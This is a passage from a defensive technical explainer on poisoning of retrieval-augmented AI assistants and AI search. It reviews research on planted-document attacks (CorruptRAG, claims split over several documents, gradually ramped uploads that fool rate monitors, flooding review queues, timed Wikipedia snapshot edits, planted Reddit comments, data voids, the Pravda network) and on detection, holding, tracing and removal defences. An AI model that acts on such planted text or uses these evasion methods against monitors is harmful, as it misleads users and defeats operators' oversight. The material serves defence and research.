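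CorruptRAG did less well when Lu and colleagues repeated it while testing their own single-document attack, ToxicRAG. It succeeded on 28% to 77% of questions and never did better than ToxicRAG. They used small models of four to eight billion parameters, much smaller collections, and a judge that counted an attack as successful only if the answer adopted the planted claim. They ran each test once, without any defence. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but even 28% would matter to a company whose assistant gives the same answer to thousands of customers.

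Adding more correct documents does not reliably stop an attack that uses a single planted text. On Natural Questions, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14% when that attack had one planted text, but CorruptRAG's two versions still succeeded 80% and 81% of the time. CorruptRAG's success rate also stayed about the same when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of five.

A detector that has no group of documents to compare must judge each one alone. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model do this, it caught 95% of documents that openly gave the assistant instructions and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. Against CorruptRAG, it caught 10% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones, so a flagged document was less likely to be poisoned than an unflagged one.

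Good published results for such filters may not carry over to new attacks. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) re-examined a content filter called RAGuard after removing one telltale feature from the planted documents in a standard test. The search still retrieved 93% of these documents for their target questions, but the share the filter missed at its working threshold rose from 19% to 76%. Its AUC fell less sharply, from 0.95 to 0.76, so an operator who looked only at the AUC could underestimate how many more attacks were getting through.

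The June filter is unlikely to help, because it looks for documents that match many questions. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested another single-document attack on 100 unrelated questions, and the planted document was retrieved for none of them. TRACE, a detector that looks for answers that recur across the retrieved passages, also becomes less sensitive when the attacker plants few documents. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which introduced TRACE, points out that an attack whose documents are retrieved less often also succeeds less often. This is true of PoisonedRAG, but the success rate of an attack designed for one document falls much less.

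Attackers who want to change many answers are easier to notice. Changing 100 answers with one document each takes 100 documents, which might show up as a burst in an account's total even though no single subject has one. Under a quota of two documents a month, submitting them would take more than four years from one account, or a month from 50 accounts. Neither counts nor quotas help against an attacker who wants to change a single answer. The remaining protection at ingestion is to compare the document's claim with approved sources and have someone review any conflict before release.

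### Claims divided among several documents

Comparing claims is harder when no single document makes the whole case. Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, spread the support for a false answer over five documents, each mostly harmless background. They tested 108 configurations to find out what makes this work:

| Change to the system | Effect on attack success, in percentage points |
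|---|---|
| Poison in both of two databases instead of one | +11.0 |
| A second database added | −8.4 |
| Five passages retrieved instead of two | +7.6 |
| Search that also follows links between documents | −6.4 |

The second database was a copy of the first, so when it was clean, it gave the model only more copies of the genuine evidence. Retrieving more passages helps this attack because the partial hints have to reach the model together. This conflicts with the usual advice that operators retrieve more passages so that genuine ones can outnumber planted ones.

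Pereira and colleagues also scored how visible the poison was, and rated most of the text in their documents as normal. The score gives the most weight to sentences that state the false answer, and this attack deliberately keeps those sentences short, so a low score was almost inevitable. The scoring program also needs both the true and the false answer as inputs, which no real detector would have. The result supports the modest point that checking documents one at a time can miss a claim that appears only when they are combined.

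Five such documents still concern one subject, so a count by subject could include them all, while a count by claim might put them in different groups or in none. But counts by subject need high limits to avoid false alarms, and five extra documents usually aren't enough to exceed them. A reviewer would be more likely to notice the five when reading all the recent documents on a subject together than when reading each one in the order it arrived.

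### Attacks that are too slow or too fast

An attacker who adds a few documents slowly can stay below any practical limit. One who needs more can gradually raise the detector's estimate of the normal rate. Suppose a subject normally gets 14 documents a week and the detector compares each week with the average of the previous eight. The attacker adds one document in the first week, two in the second and so on, up to eight in the eighth, which raises the average from 14 to 18.5. Nine more in the ninth week bring the attacker's total to 45 and that week's count to 23, which is 2.4 standard deviations above the true rate but only 1.0 above the detector's estimate.

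The best measurement of this effect comes from a different monitoring problem, detecting groups of accounts that query a model to train a copy of it. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) compared a campaign that began abruptly with one that grew steadily through the eight weeks used to set the monitor's normal level. Once the campaigns reached full volume, the monitor caught the abrupt one 95% of the time and the gradual one 12%. Fixing the normal level from the earliest weeks raised detection of the gradual campaign to 44%, with 5.2% false alarms. But this sharply reduced detection of campaigns in later weeks, presumably because ordinary use had changed by then.

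Document collections also change, so an operator can't keep using an old estimate of the usual rate forever. One remedy is to estimate the rate only from documents that someone has reviewed. Another is to keep a running total, with no time limit, of unreviewed documents that support a claim found in no approved source. Five documents with the same unfamiliar return limit would then stand out whether they arrived in an hour or a year. The running total works only if the program recognises the claim each time, and it would also count honest errors that people copy from one another.

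An alarm can also go off but miss most of a campaign. In the same study, an attacker with 50 accounts gave the most conspicuous questions to five of them. The monitor detected the campaign 92% of the time, but it flagged none of the other 45 accounts. In a document collection, a few crude copies could similarly draw attention away from better-written documents on the same subject, and removing only the flagged documents would leave the effective ones in place.

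Very fast attacks succeed when a system makes documents searchable before it has checked them, as some do to keep their answers current. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, simulated a checking program that had fallen behind. With no time limit on unchecked documents, searches returned planted ones a median of 34 times. When the system hid documents whose checks had not finished by a deadline, the median fell to seven.

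Keeping documents hidden until the check had finished avoided this exposure. It delayed legitimate documents by 6.3 seconds, compared with 0.003 seconds when the system published them immediately. Few collections need new text faster than that, so automated checks should normally finish before publication. The choice is harder with human review, which takes hours. In either case, a planted document that passes the check stays visible.

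### Edits to existing pages

An attacker who edits an existing document does not increase the number of documents. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) defines its attack as replacing the text of one document with an edited version, which leaves the collection the same size. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) studies edits that stay close to the original documents but are meant to turn a system's answers for or against a position on a whole topic.

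When someone puts a false sentence into an established page, a burst detector that counts edits records only one event. The new version is also a near-duplicate of the old one, so a program that looks for copies may treat the change as routine maintenance. Detection based on users' questions can also miss the edit, because the page already has wide demand and doesn't count as recent if the program dates it by its creation. The false sentence also benefits from the page's existing ranking and readers.

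The program should treat every changed passage as a new arrival, with its own date and contributor, and show the reviewer the difference between the versions. This can make edits easier to review than new documents. If someone changes "30 days" to "10 days" in a 400-word page, the reviewer has one number to check. Large rewrites are harder to review because the reviewer can miss a false detail among many harmless changes.

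Readers can't be relied on to catch what the program misses. *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) repeated a small test of how the site corrects errors and found "surprisingly similar results", although both the site and its community had changed. Some false edits last for years. In July 2008 a 17-year-old student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. The name stayed for six years. Hundreds of websites, several newspapers and a few books from university presses repeated it, and Wikipedia later cited one of the newspapers as a source. By then, a program that checked the claim by counting the sources that agreed with it would have found hundreds, all derived from that one edit.

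## Reviewing alarms, removing documents and testing the safeguards

When an alarm goes off, users may ask about the subject of the flagged documents before anyone has read them. The operator has to decide in advance what the system does with those documents until they are reviewed.

### What users see during a review

Keeping the documents in the staging area protects users best, because the model never receives them. If the documents turn out to be genuine, users will have gone without them unnecessarily.

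The system can instead rank suspicious documents lower. In the laptop example, the false passage scored 0.993 and came first. If the search program multiplies that score by 0.9, it falls to 0.894 and the passage drops to sixth place, just behind the warranty passage at 0.906. With k = 5, the false passage no longer reaches the model. But if the shop had no warranty page, the false passage would take fifth place and reach the model, so a penalty is unreliable on subjects with few documents.

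A third option is to use the documents and put a warning beside the answer. Readers can then judge for themselves, but the warning may be lost when someone pastes the answer into an e-mail.

The choice depends on how the possible harms compare. Let p be the probability that a flagged group is an attack, H the harm from using a poisoned group during the review, and D the harm from withholding a genuine one. Holding the group is better than using it if

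p × H > (1 − p) × D

If one flagged group in 11 is an attack, the operator should hold flagged groups whenever H is more than ten times D.

A medical collection will usually meet that condition. A false page that doubles a drug's dose could kill a patient, whereas staff can normally work from the previous guidance for another day. An urgent safety notice, such as a recall of a contaminated drug, is an exception because delaying it is also dangerous. A pharmacist should confirm the notice with the regulator at once, and the assistant can refer questions about the drug to the pharmacy until it is confirmed.

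A news collection loses much of its value if the system holds back every flagged report. The system can instead rank these reports lower, give the outlet and time of each, and describe the claim as unconfirmed. It should still hold back claims that people might act on immediately, such as an evacuation order.

### Holding periods and the Wikipedia snapshots

An operator can also hold every new document for a fixed period, whether or not it triggers an alarm, to give people time to notice false documents. The best evidence on how long to wait comes from research on the training data of language models.

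Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of its whole text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker can change an article just before the snapshot program copies it. The snapshot keeps the change even if an editor undoes it on the site minutes later.

At the time, the program started on the 1st and 20th of each month, went through the English articles in a fixed order and needed nearly a day. Because its speed hardly varied, an attacker could predict when it would reach an article:

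expected time = start of this run + time taken to reach the article in the last run

If the program reached an article 6 hours and 10 minutes into its last run and the next run starts at midnight, it should reach that article at about 6:10 a.m. Most such predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

Without making any edits themselves, the researchers combined the timing errors with 18 months of records on how quickly editors undid bad changes. They estimated that an attacker could get false edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Zou and colleagues cite this estimate, which applies to snapshots, not the live site. The estimate is cautious in allowing only one attempt per article, but it ignores the address bans and editing limits that would probably stop anyone from working on that scale. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.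 Smaller editions were often easier targets because their snapshots ran on a more predictable schedule.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place all day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to undo a false edit, so this would protect about 90% of the articles (1 − 2.5/24). They also proposed that Wikipedia hold each copied article for a while and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in that time. Limiting this step to trusted editors prevents an attacker from using it to delete correct text.

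Their records show how much a longer wait would gain:

| Time since the bad edit | Share that editors had undone |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | about 68% |
| 1 day | 90% |

The first hour of a hold achieves far more than the next 23, so a one-hour hold might suit a news collection, while a collection of reference articles can easily wait a day.

These shares count only edits that somebody undid, so they leave out falsehoods that nobody noticed. They also depend on the edits staying visible. Thousands of people could read a live Wikipedia page while its copy waited, but a document in a company's staging area may have no readers. A hold achieves nothing unless someone looks at the document, so the company should show it to people who know the subject. Under Wikipedia's pending changes, by contrast, an edit waits until a reviewer decides on it, however long that takes.

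In January 2026, Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, dropped its mid-month snapshot and released a new type of export, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes how the new system builds its files from a stored table of page content. Neither page mentions random order, a holding period or poisoning. A monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but a false edit captured in a snapshot now stays in the latest one for about a month instead of about two weeks. The 6.5% estimate describes the old system, which still produces a combined file of articles, and may not apply to the new one.

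An operator who copies a public wiki at 2:00 every night creates the same opening. Someone can add a false sentence at 1:55, and the assistant may use it until the following night even if an editor removes it at 2:05. The operator can vary the copying time, or hold each copied page for a day and check whether anyone has undone the change before indexing the page.

### The reviewers' workload

Suppose a collection receives 1,000 batches of uploads a month, one of them an attack, and the detector has a false-positive rate of 1%. Reviewers then get about ten false alarms a month, regardless of the detector's recall. The table compares two recall figures that Pathak and Sharma measured at that false-positive rate. A classifier at ingestion had 4.2% recall, and a detector that monitors users' questions once the documents are searchable had 100%. The table assumes ten documents per batch and four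 minutes to review each document.

| | Recall of 4.2% | Recall of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms a month | about 10 | about 11 |
| Attacks found | one in about 24 months | one a month |
| Alarms reviewed per attack found | about 239 | about 11 |
| Review time per attack found | about 159 hours | about 7 hours |

If reviewers opened ten batches a month at random, they would find an attack once in 100 months, so the weaker detector is about four times better than chance. But it still has a 36% chance of finding no attack in two years, and reviewers who have seen 200 false alarms may well release the real attack. Holding the batches it flags is also harder to justify, because the harm from poison would have to be about 238 times the harm from delay for holding them to be worthwhile.

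Attackers can also exploit the queue. If alarms arrive at random and a reviewer has time for one a day on average, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait for a decision:

wait in days = 1 / (reviews possible per day − alarms per day)

With 11 alarms in a 30-day month, the wait for review is about 1.6 days. If an attacker sends 16 harmless batches to set off the detector, the wait rises to ten days, including for genuine documents in the queue. An operator who releases batches automatically after a week would then let a real attack through unread. It is safer to limit how many batches each account can have in the queue and to review urgent subjects first.

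A reviewer should see the whole group at once, beside the approved document on the subject. The reviewer should first check where the documents came from, since this is usually quickest, and then compare the claim with a source that the contributors don't control. If a document appears to come from the payroll office, the reviewer should call the number in the staff directory, not the one in the document.

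If the claim is true, the reviewer releases the exact versions they read. If it is false, the operator should keep a copy as evidence and check what else the same accounts have added. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026) follows a similar order for poisoned agent memories. The system isolates the memory and sends a copy to analysts, who delete or relabel the record only after examining it.

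### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

When poison gets past every check, the first sign may be a user who reports a wrong answer. RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, works back from the reported question and answer:

1. It retrieves the k passages closest to the question.
2. For each passage, it asks a language model whether the text encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
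3. It sets aside the passages that do and searches again.
4. It stops once it has found k passages that don't.

The method missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones across three kinds of attack and three sets of questions. The operator then asks the question again without the flagged passages. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the cause is probably an error it learned in training. If the answer changes, the passages were responsible, but they may be legitimate pages that are out of date.

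RAGForensics does much worse when the attacker wants the assistant to refuse to answer. The poisoned texts in such attacks contain instructions that also mislead the model doing the tracing. Largely the same team developed RAGOrigin to deal with this, as Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Who Taught the Lie?*

RAGOrigin ranks the passages by similarity to the question and gives them to the model in groups of k. It continues until half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. If the first five passages produce it and the next five don't, the search stops at ten. RAGOrigin then scores each of these passages:

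score = (E + Q + A) / 3

E is the passage's similarity to the question. Q measures how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage, and A measures how well it can predict the wrong answer. The program puts all three on a common scale, divides the scores into two clusters and flags the cluster with the higher scores.

| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passages missed, false-answer attacks | 0–1% | 0% |
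| Poisoned passages missed, refusal attacks | 54–87% | 0% |
| Clean passages wrongly flagged | 0–6% | 0–3% |
| Attack success after deletion, false-answer attacks | 0–5% | 0–1% |
| Attack success after deletion, refusal attacks | 55–97% | 0% |

The first three rows cover Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the last two cover five sets of questions. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per report on a server with eight graphics processors, and the calls to a commercial model cost at most $0.0004. It is therefore practical for an operator to trace every complaint.

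The program should not automatically delete the passages it flags, though. Both methods rely on honest user reports and look for the passages behind an answer whether or not the answer is false. If an attacker reports the correct 30-day limit as an error, the program will probably flag the shop's own returns policy. RAGOrigin's clustering always produces a higher-scoring group, so it flags something even when no document is at fault. Because both methods judge passages largely one at a time, they may also miss a claim that an attacker has divided among several documents.

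### Removing the documents and correcting past answers

An operator who can't tell which documents caused a problem may have to switch off the whole assistant, a risk that Japan's AI Safety Institute describes in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026). Tracing makes it possible to hide only the suspect passages. Removing them completely takes longer, because copies survive in several places:

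| Place | How the poison can return |
|---|---|
| Original file or web page | A connector copies it again at the next scan |
| Copies of the index on other machines | A search reaches a machine that hasn't updated |
| Summaries made from the document | The system retrieves the claim from the summary |
| Cache of recent answers | The system repeats an old answer without searching |
| Notes saved by AI agents | An agent uses the claim in a later session |
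| Backups | Someone restores an old version |

The NHI Management Group advises investigators to check sources, indexes, caches and logs as one chain. The operator should remove the document from the source first, or the connector may copy it back into the index. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions rebuilding the whole index as another option, but this restores the poisoned text if the source files still contain it. A list of banned hashes blocks exact copies, but it misses a copy with even one character changed.

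The operator also has to find the people who received false answers. This requires a log of every question and answer, with the exact version of each passage the model received. If a false page was live for 12 days and was retrieved for 400 answers, the operator can ask those 400 questions again without the page. Perhaps 60 of the answers change in a way that matters, and the operator should contact the users who received them. Those answers may also have gone into other systems, so the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends recording where each output was used, such as a web page or an e-mail template. Employees may have repeated the claim in their own documents, as Bob might have done with Eve's sales figures, so the operator should search the collection for it.

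All of this depends on how long the company keeps its logs. If the weaker detector takes two years to find an attack and the company deletes its logs after 90 days, the company can no longer identify most of the people affected. Keeping logs longer means storing more personal data, but the company can limit this by deleting the text of the questions sooner than the passage and user identifiers.

### The acceptance test

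An operator can test the whole process with harmless documents about something that does not exist. The made-up code that Pathak and Sharma planted is one model, because it can reach an answer only through the test documents. But it contradicts nothing, so it can't show whether the system compares claims with approved sources. For that, the shop could approve a page saying that customers may return an invented laptop, the Harrow 12, within 30 days. It then sends in documents that say 10 days:

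| Test | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| Five reworded documents from five accounts on one day | The system holds all five |
| Five reworded documents, one a week | The system holds the group before it fills the search results |
| One document | The system holds it because it contradicts the approved page |
| An edit to the approved page | The assistant keeps using the old version |
| A genuine bulk upload on one subject | Reviewers release it within the agreed time |
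| Removal of a document released for the test | The 10-day limit disappears from every answer |

The operator should test every route in its inventory, including e-mail, connectors and the notes that agents save. The reviewers should not know which documents are tests. Real customers are unlikely to ask about the Harrow 12, but the operator should still restrict the test documents to test accounts where the system allows it.

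The operator should measure the share of test attacks the system catches, the time from upload to decision, the number of false alarms, and the share of test questions that get the false answer. It should ask these questions before the upload, during the review and after the removal. An answer should count as wrong only if it endorses the 10-day limit.

Small tests can give too much confidence. If an operator sends five test attacks through each of eight routes and catches all 40, the true share of missed attacks could be as high as 7% overall and 45% for any single route, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 genuine batches without a false alarm. A collection that receives 1,000 batches a month gets that many in nine days, but the test sample should include plenty of bulk uploads on a single subject, because ordinary mixed batches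 are too easy to tell from an attack.

Published results can't replace this test. Xu and colleagues found no shared system for comparing defences under the same attacks, and few experiments in which the attacker knew about the defence. They recommend testing each control separately against an attacker who knows everything about it except its secrets. A colleague who knows the alarm limits should therefore write some of the test documents. The operator should also run part of the test on a copy of the system with the other controls switched off, because one working control can hide the failure of another. The operator should repeat the test after adding a route or changing the embedding model, since a similarity threshold that worked with the old model may catch far fewer attacks with the new one.

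## Systems that search the open web

A company can hold an upload in staging until someone has read it, but an assistant that searches the web uses pages published by other people. Its operator can't vet the authors, limit how much each one posts or delete what turns out to be false. The operator can decide only which sites to use, how high to rank each page, and how the model should treat what it finds.

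On the open web, each publishing site runs its own contributor controls for its own reasons. A forum that removes insults has no reason to check a post's claim about a shop's returns limit. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten AI search services, six Chinese and four Western, and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. Of each service's ten most-cited sites, between six and ten accepted posts from ordinary users. The team then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited sites. Both steps were easy or moderately easy on 15 of them, and 18 published posts within minutes or with no visible delay.

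Operators don't always choose sources for their reliability. Doubao, a Chinese assistant, took 26% of its citations from sites linked to its owner, ByteDance, 13.5 times those sites' share on the other services. Operators also largely control ranking. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), AI search engines rewrite each question into several searches, rank pages by how well they match in meaning, and cite mostly from the top of that ranking, which differs from Google's and Bing's. An attacker therefore needs to create a page that ranks well or add text to one that already does.

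### A comment on a page that already ranks well

The Cornell Tech study by Zhang and colleagues tested the second approach on deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a report with sources. The team gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as cancelling an internet contract. Pages written by users made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. The discussion site Reddit supplied 54% to 71% of those pages, while Wikipedia and four other sites together supplied 6% to 9%.

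The agents kept retrieving the same pages, even though an agent words its searches differently each time. On at least 10 of the 11 subjects, each agent retrieved the same user-written page for two or more questions. One agent found the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question about two vacuum cleaners. An attacker can look for such pages by running likely searches.

To avoid misleading real readers, the researchers changed the search results on their way to the agent. For each subject, they added about 13 words to one page to recommend something that doesn't exist, such as a restaurant called Sol Azteca.

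| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered text | Reports naming the fake, once retrieved | Reports naming the fake, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

Even the rates in the last column are probably higher than a real attack would achieve. The researchers added the words to the extract of about 25 words that a search engine returns with each result. A real search engine chooses the extract and could easily pick another sentence from a long thread. Moderators also had no chance to delete the comment. The choice of extract matters less if the agent reads whole pages. When the team put about 130 words at the end of full Reddit threads, on three pages per subject, the fake appeared in 30% to 53% of reports after retrieval.

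All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might repeat less false information. How often the agents repeated it also varied by subject. Once retrieved, an invented roadside-assistance firm appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%.

The team counted commercial agents' citations but didn't attack the agents, because that would have meant posting false text on the live web. User-written pages made up 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and only 3 of 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may read such pages without citing them, but the difference suggests that operators have a good deal of control over how exposed their agents are to this attack.

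### The cost of leaving out user-written sites

Zhang and colleagues also blocked one of the agents from using eight user-written sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This stops any attack through those sites, and the average quality of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale.

The scores probably miss most of the loss. A language model assigned them, and the researchers point out that they mainly reflect how well the agent's own model writes. The agent didn't look for replacements for the removed pages, so its reports drew on an average of 10.2 pages instead of 12.5. For someone whose internet provider makes it hard to cancel, the missing pages may be the ones by customers who managed it, and a fluent report without their advice can still score well.

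Checking the text instead of the site did not work. The planted sentences were more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter that removes odd-sounding text would discard genuine comments and keep the planted ones. Reversing the filter would help little, because its AUC would be at most 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing finished reports also failed, because a planted recommendation changes only a small part of a report. The team estimated that using a language model to screen every user-written page would increase model calls by 7% to 11%, but didn't test how many planted comments it would catch.

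Forum moderators have more options. In June 2026 the moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, they said that companies selling these products were posting there to influence chatbots' answers. Members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). A new thread each week has less time to become a page that agents retrieve repeatedly, and a planted comment competes with more comments there. But honest members can no longer start their own discussions on these subjects, and sellers can still comment.

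Zhang and colleagues then estimated what such a seller could achieve. They adapted 460 questions from supplement forums and planted a recommendation for a nonexistent compound, whose name a real attacker could use to sell a product. The agent encountered the recommendation on 99 questions, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) mentioned the compound.

### Subjects that nobody else has written about

An attacker's page doesn't need to be popular if no other page answers the question. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested this by publishing an article on his own website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which described an invented contest in South Dakota. The site gets little traffic, as Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, but ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then credited him with hot-dog-eating talent.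 The trick took about 20 minutes. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that the subject is easy to dominate because hardly anyone searches for it. Such a subject is a data void, meaning that few reliable documents exist on it and planted ones are easy to find.

Google later changed its spam policy, which governs when it demotes or removes pages that try to manipulate its results. Demoting a page does little in a data void, because a page without competitors still ranks first. Removing the page works, but Google has to find it, and a single article on a journalist's own site gives an automatic check little evidence of manipulation to detect.

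Germain's joke was a single trial on a subject with no competition. Liu and colleagues compared subjects with different amounts of competition. They wrote about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on a much-discussed question, and posted one article about each on nine sites that the AI services often cited. The percentages below count answers from the first day on which a service cited one of the articles:

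| Subject | Services that cited it within a week | Answers citing it | Answers repeating its distinctive details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

Counting from the first citation leaves out the days before it and the services that never cited the articles. If the 1,004 answers collected that week were split evenly among the three subjects, about 39% of all answers on the concept cited the articles, compared with about 9% on the product and 5% on the opinion.

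The product was as new to the web as the concept but did much worse, probably because the test questions asked what to buy and many pages compare real products. Whether there is a void therefore depends more on the question than on the name. An attacker can also create a void by coining a term and spreading it so that curious people look it up.

The choice of site seemed to matter more than the number of posts. In a test using five pairs of matching articles on obscure travel destinations, the article on a frequently cited site always appeared in answers before the one on a rarely cited site. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear at all, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog got no citations in a week. Germain succeeded with one page on a personal site, perhaps because no other page answered the question, whereas the destinations already had some coverage.

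Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented imaging method. Within 28 minutes of payment, the firm had published 13 posts on five sites, and an hour later Doubao cited one and repeated made-up details from it. One purchase can't show how often such firms succeed. The accounts the firm used had long posted on unrelated commercial subjects, so a rule against new accounts would not have stopped them.

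Deleting a page also takes time to have an effect. The team deleted its own articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing the one about the invented concept when the test ended four days later.

### The Pravda network

The best-known case of mass publication is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. That is about 10,000 a day. The Czech news site Centrum.cz reports that Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, examined hundreds of thousands of the German articles and concluded that they are intended mainly for chatbots.

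In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. All ten did so at least sometimes, and seven cited the network's articles directly, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*.

Other researchers found far fewer traces of the network. In NDR's test, chatbots cited it on only 2 of 30 questions. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. They blamed gaps in reliable coverage more than deliberate manipulation of the models. Watson's *KI-Chatbots und Nachrichten* reports that the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation examined more than 4,500 source references from five systems and found that Claude had linked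 to the network seven times.

In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which studies how disinformation spreads, published a much higher figure. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover, such as the claim that Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71% of another 128.

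### Why the results differ so much

Some of the variation comes from what the researchers counted:

| Test | Subject of the questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims from the network | Answers repeating the claim | 33% |
| NDR | 30 questions | Questions on which chatbots cited the network | 7% |
| Agora | Current politics and society | Claude's links to the network, as a share of all systems' links | under 0.2% |
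| GDI | Claims without mainstream coverage | Answers repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |

An answer can repeat a claim without citing the network. In NewsGuard's test, chatbots cited the network's pages 56 times, according to Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT*. The test had 450 answers, so only about 12% cited the network, even though the questions were about its own claims. GDI's researchers also noticed that Claude sometimes searched the web without giving citations, so counting links alone would miss some of its sources.

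An answer can also repeat a claim without endorsing it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% of all 128 answers for Claude and 34% for Mistral, much less than the headline figure of 70%.

Agora's result looks tiny because it is a share of links, not of answers. If Claude supplied a fifth of the 4,500 references and gave ten per answer, it produced about 90 answers. Its seven links, if each was in a different answer, would then be in about 8% of them, close to NDR's figure. NDR's sample was also small, and two out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 22%.

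The choice of questions probably matters most. Suppose 1% of people's questions fall into a data void, and chatbots repeat a false claim in 70% of answers to those questions and 1% of answers to the rest. The overall rate is then 0.01 × 70% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.7%. GDI's figure applies to questions in data voids, which a random sample of ordinary questions would mostly miss.

The wording of a question also affects which sources chatbots refer to. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked chatbots about the war in Ukraine and found that about 18% of answers referred to Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources. The share was roughly 25% for questions with a manipulative slant and just over 10% for neutral ones, according to Odessa Journal.

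This matters when somebody uses such a figure to estimate harm. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* applies the 18% to chatbot use in the European Union and estimates 504,060 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. If most people ask neutral questions, the same calculation gives under 300,000. It also counts every answer that refers to a Russian source as influenced by it, even one that cites the source to reject it. However, the calculation also assumes that each person who uses chatbots for news visits only once a month, which lowers the estimate.

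Test results also depend on the model version. The think tank Demos tested five companies' models on 50 lurid claims from a fake Russian human rights group. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that about 17% of answers relayed the propaganda and 52% rejected it. OpenAI replied that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral said that its finished product has safeguards the raw model lacks. Both objections are fair, but other companies build assistants on raw models.

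Data voids and mass publication together could explain these results. A single page can fill a data void, as the hot-dog page showed, but a network's operators can't know which obscure claim people will ask about, or in which language. Publishing 10,000 articles a day improves the chance that one of them is the only answer to some question. None of these tests shows that repetition alone changes answers on subjects that reliable sources cover well.

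### What lists and alarms could have caught

A blocklist names the sites a system may not use, and an allowlist names the only ones it may. GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and for only one with it. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim either way (10 and 13 of the 34). The sample is too small to rule out a change of more than ten percentage points in either direction. Still, a blocklist removes only the sites it names, and others may carry the same claim.

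New domains are also easy to add. According to Centrum.cz, the network launched 41 between April and December 2022, about one a week. A blocklist needs constant updates to keep up, so GDI proposes a dynamic one.

An allowlist blocks unknown addresses from the start, but it can also exclude many of the sites a service cites. If each service in Liu and colleagues' study had kept only its 20 most-cited sites, it would have lost between 29% and 80% of its citations. It would still have been open to attack, because on average about 13 of those 20 sites let ordinary users publish.

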